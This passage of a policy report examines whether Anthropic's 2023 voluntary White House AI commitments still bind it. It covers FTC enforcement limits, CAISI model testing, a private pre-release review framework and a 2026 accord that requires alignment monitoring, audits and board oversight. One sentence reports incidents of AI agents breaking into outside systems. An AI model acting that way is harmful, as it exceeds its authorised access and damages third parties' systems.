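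Even a successful case would protect the pledges only indirectly, because deception law forbids false claims about a promise but does not force a company to keep making it. Anthropic could limit its future exposure by announcing that it had withdrawn, which would leave the FTC no current claim to challenge. The threat of enforcement therefore gives a cautious company some reason to publish fewer promises. State authorities have almost the same powers as the FTC, according to Kelley Drye, and many states also let consumers sue, but the same limitation applies. SB 53 separately forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a false claim about testing for weapons but not one about research on discrimination.

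After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI developers, according to Baker Botts. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that Anthropic is one of them. Nothing suggests that the investigation covers the 2023 pledges. Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, and the FTC's July proposal treats some undisclosed steering of AI outputs as deception. With those priorities, the FTC seems unlikely to bring its first case over a promise to the Biden administration about bias research.

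### The voluntary arrangements that Trump kept or created

Under the Trump administration, the US AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI, continued to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). The Carnegie Endowment had expected the institute to survive because it had support in both parties and because other countries' institutes would test American models if the United States didn't.

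CAISI's work gives the government a continuing role in two of the 2023 commitments, on red-teaming and information sharing. Anthropic cites its work with CAISI under both headings on its commitments page. But in the announcement Fortune quotes, the agency described its agreements as a way to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. It did not present them as fulfilling the 2023 pledges, and they cover only part of what the companies promised.

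In June 2026, Trump went further and ordered officials to set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought he was responding to the cybersecurity risks of such models. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, pointed out in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* that an order relying on voluntary review creates neither a comprehensive regulatory regime nor a safe harbor. The process therefore wouldn't count as "regulations" under the duration clause.

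On 4 August officials presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the companies agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on people familiar with the process and on other press reports. A developer can submit a closed model to the government for up to 30 days before release, and should do so when the model is nearly ready to launch. The framework reportedly applies to state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said officials had defined neither term clearly. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

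During the review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and log access to it in detail. The company's employees would reportedly have limited access as well. These limits touch on internal use, which the 2023 text largely missed. The White House asked for testing of "major public releases", so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without breaking its red-teaming pledge.

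None of the reported details of the August framework suggests that it refers to the 2023 commitments, though it isn't possible to tell. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that the public cannot judge the quality of the government's benchmarks or see who is shaping the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, made a similar complaint. Opponents of heavy regulation also criticized the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was devising a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors that could prove more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

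Secrecy also weakens any legal case against a company that breaks its agreement with officials. Wang and colleagues could score companies on the 2023 commitments because anyone can read them. If an agreement is unpublished, the company has told consumers nothing specific, so the FTC would have little to compare with its conduct.

### The accord that Anthropic signed

The administration did publish its next agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as two pages long, including a signature page.

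Each company agreed to four layers of control over its frontier models. It will monitor their capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

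The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments in one area, the oversight of companies' controls. In 2023 the White House asked companies to use independent experts in red-teaming, but it did not ask for an outside check of their controls as a whole or give boards a role. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no agreed method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

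The 2023 commitments do not appear in the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, or in other published accounts of the accord. The signatories agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices, which resembles the forum that companies promised to set up or join in 2023. But the quoted text and the law firms' summaries include nothing on bounties, marking content, public reports on models, research on bias or help with social problems. The accord may also protect model weights indirectly through its cybersecurity controls, but it does not address theft by insiders.

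The companies that made the 2023 commitments intended them to last until regulation took over. The 2026 signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them. The accord therefore has no end condition, and Anthropic could not argue later that a new statute had released it. This suits the administration. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

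Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Unlike the 2023 commitments, it does have a schedule. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 to discuss how to carry it out. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Each company's own directors will do that review, and the White House did not mention publishing the results, but the companies at least have to prepare for questions about their compliance.

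### Binding, lapsed or superseded

The argument that the 2023 commitments still morally bind Anthropic rests mainly on the company's own statements. It publicly promised to follow them until a stated condition was met, that condition has probably not been met, and Clark confirmed in 2025 that the company was still following all of them. Trump's description of his own accord supports this view, perhaps unintentionally. If an unenforceable document from 2026 can morally bind six companies, then the five of them that made unenforceable promises in 2023 are also bound by those promises. The argument is weakened by the fact that the companies only stated an intention, and the looser pledges require so little that a company could honor them without changing anything.

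Others could reasonably regard the commitments as having lapsed in practice. Biden's White House collected them as an interim measure before legislation that Congress never passed, and no one in the current White House appears to be asking whether companies keep them. Anthropic had still not added its promised section on them by July 2026, but it has kept working with CAISI, a government office that wants the information. That pattern suggests an active counterpart in government matters more than the wording of a promise. It shows that a company faces very few consequences for neglecting the promise, but not that the promise has ended.

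The claim that newer arrangements have superseded the commitments is strongest for catastrophic risks. On weapons, cyberattacks and stolen weights, Anthropic now answers to California and the EU, and it has a more detailed accord with the White House than it had in 2023, so losing the old pledges would matter little for those risks. The claim fails for bias and discrimination, because neither California's SB 53 nor the accord mentions research on them. The 2023 promise is still the most direct one to cite for anyone in the United States who wants to hold Anthropic to that research. Anthropic itself has not claimed that anything replaced the commitments.
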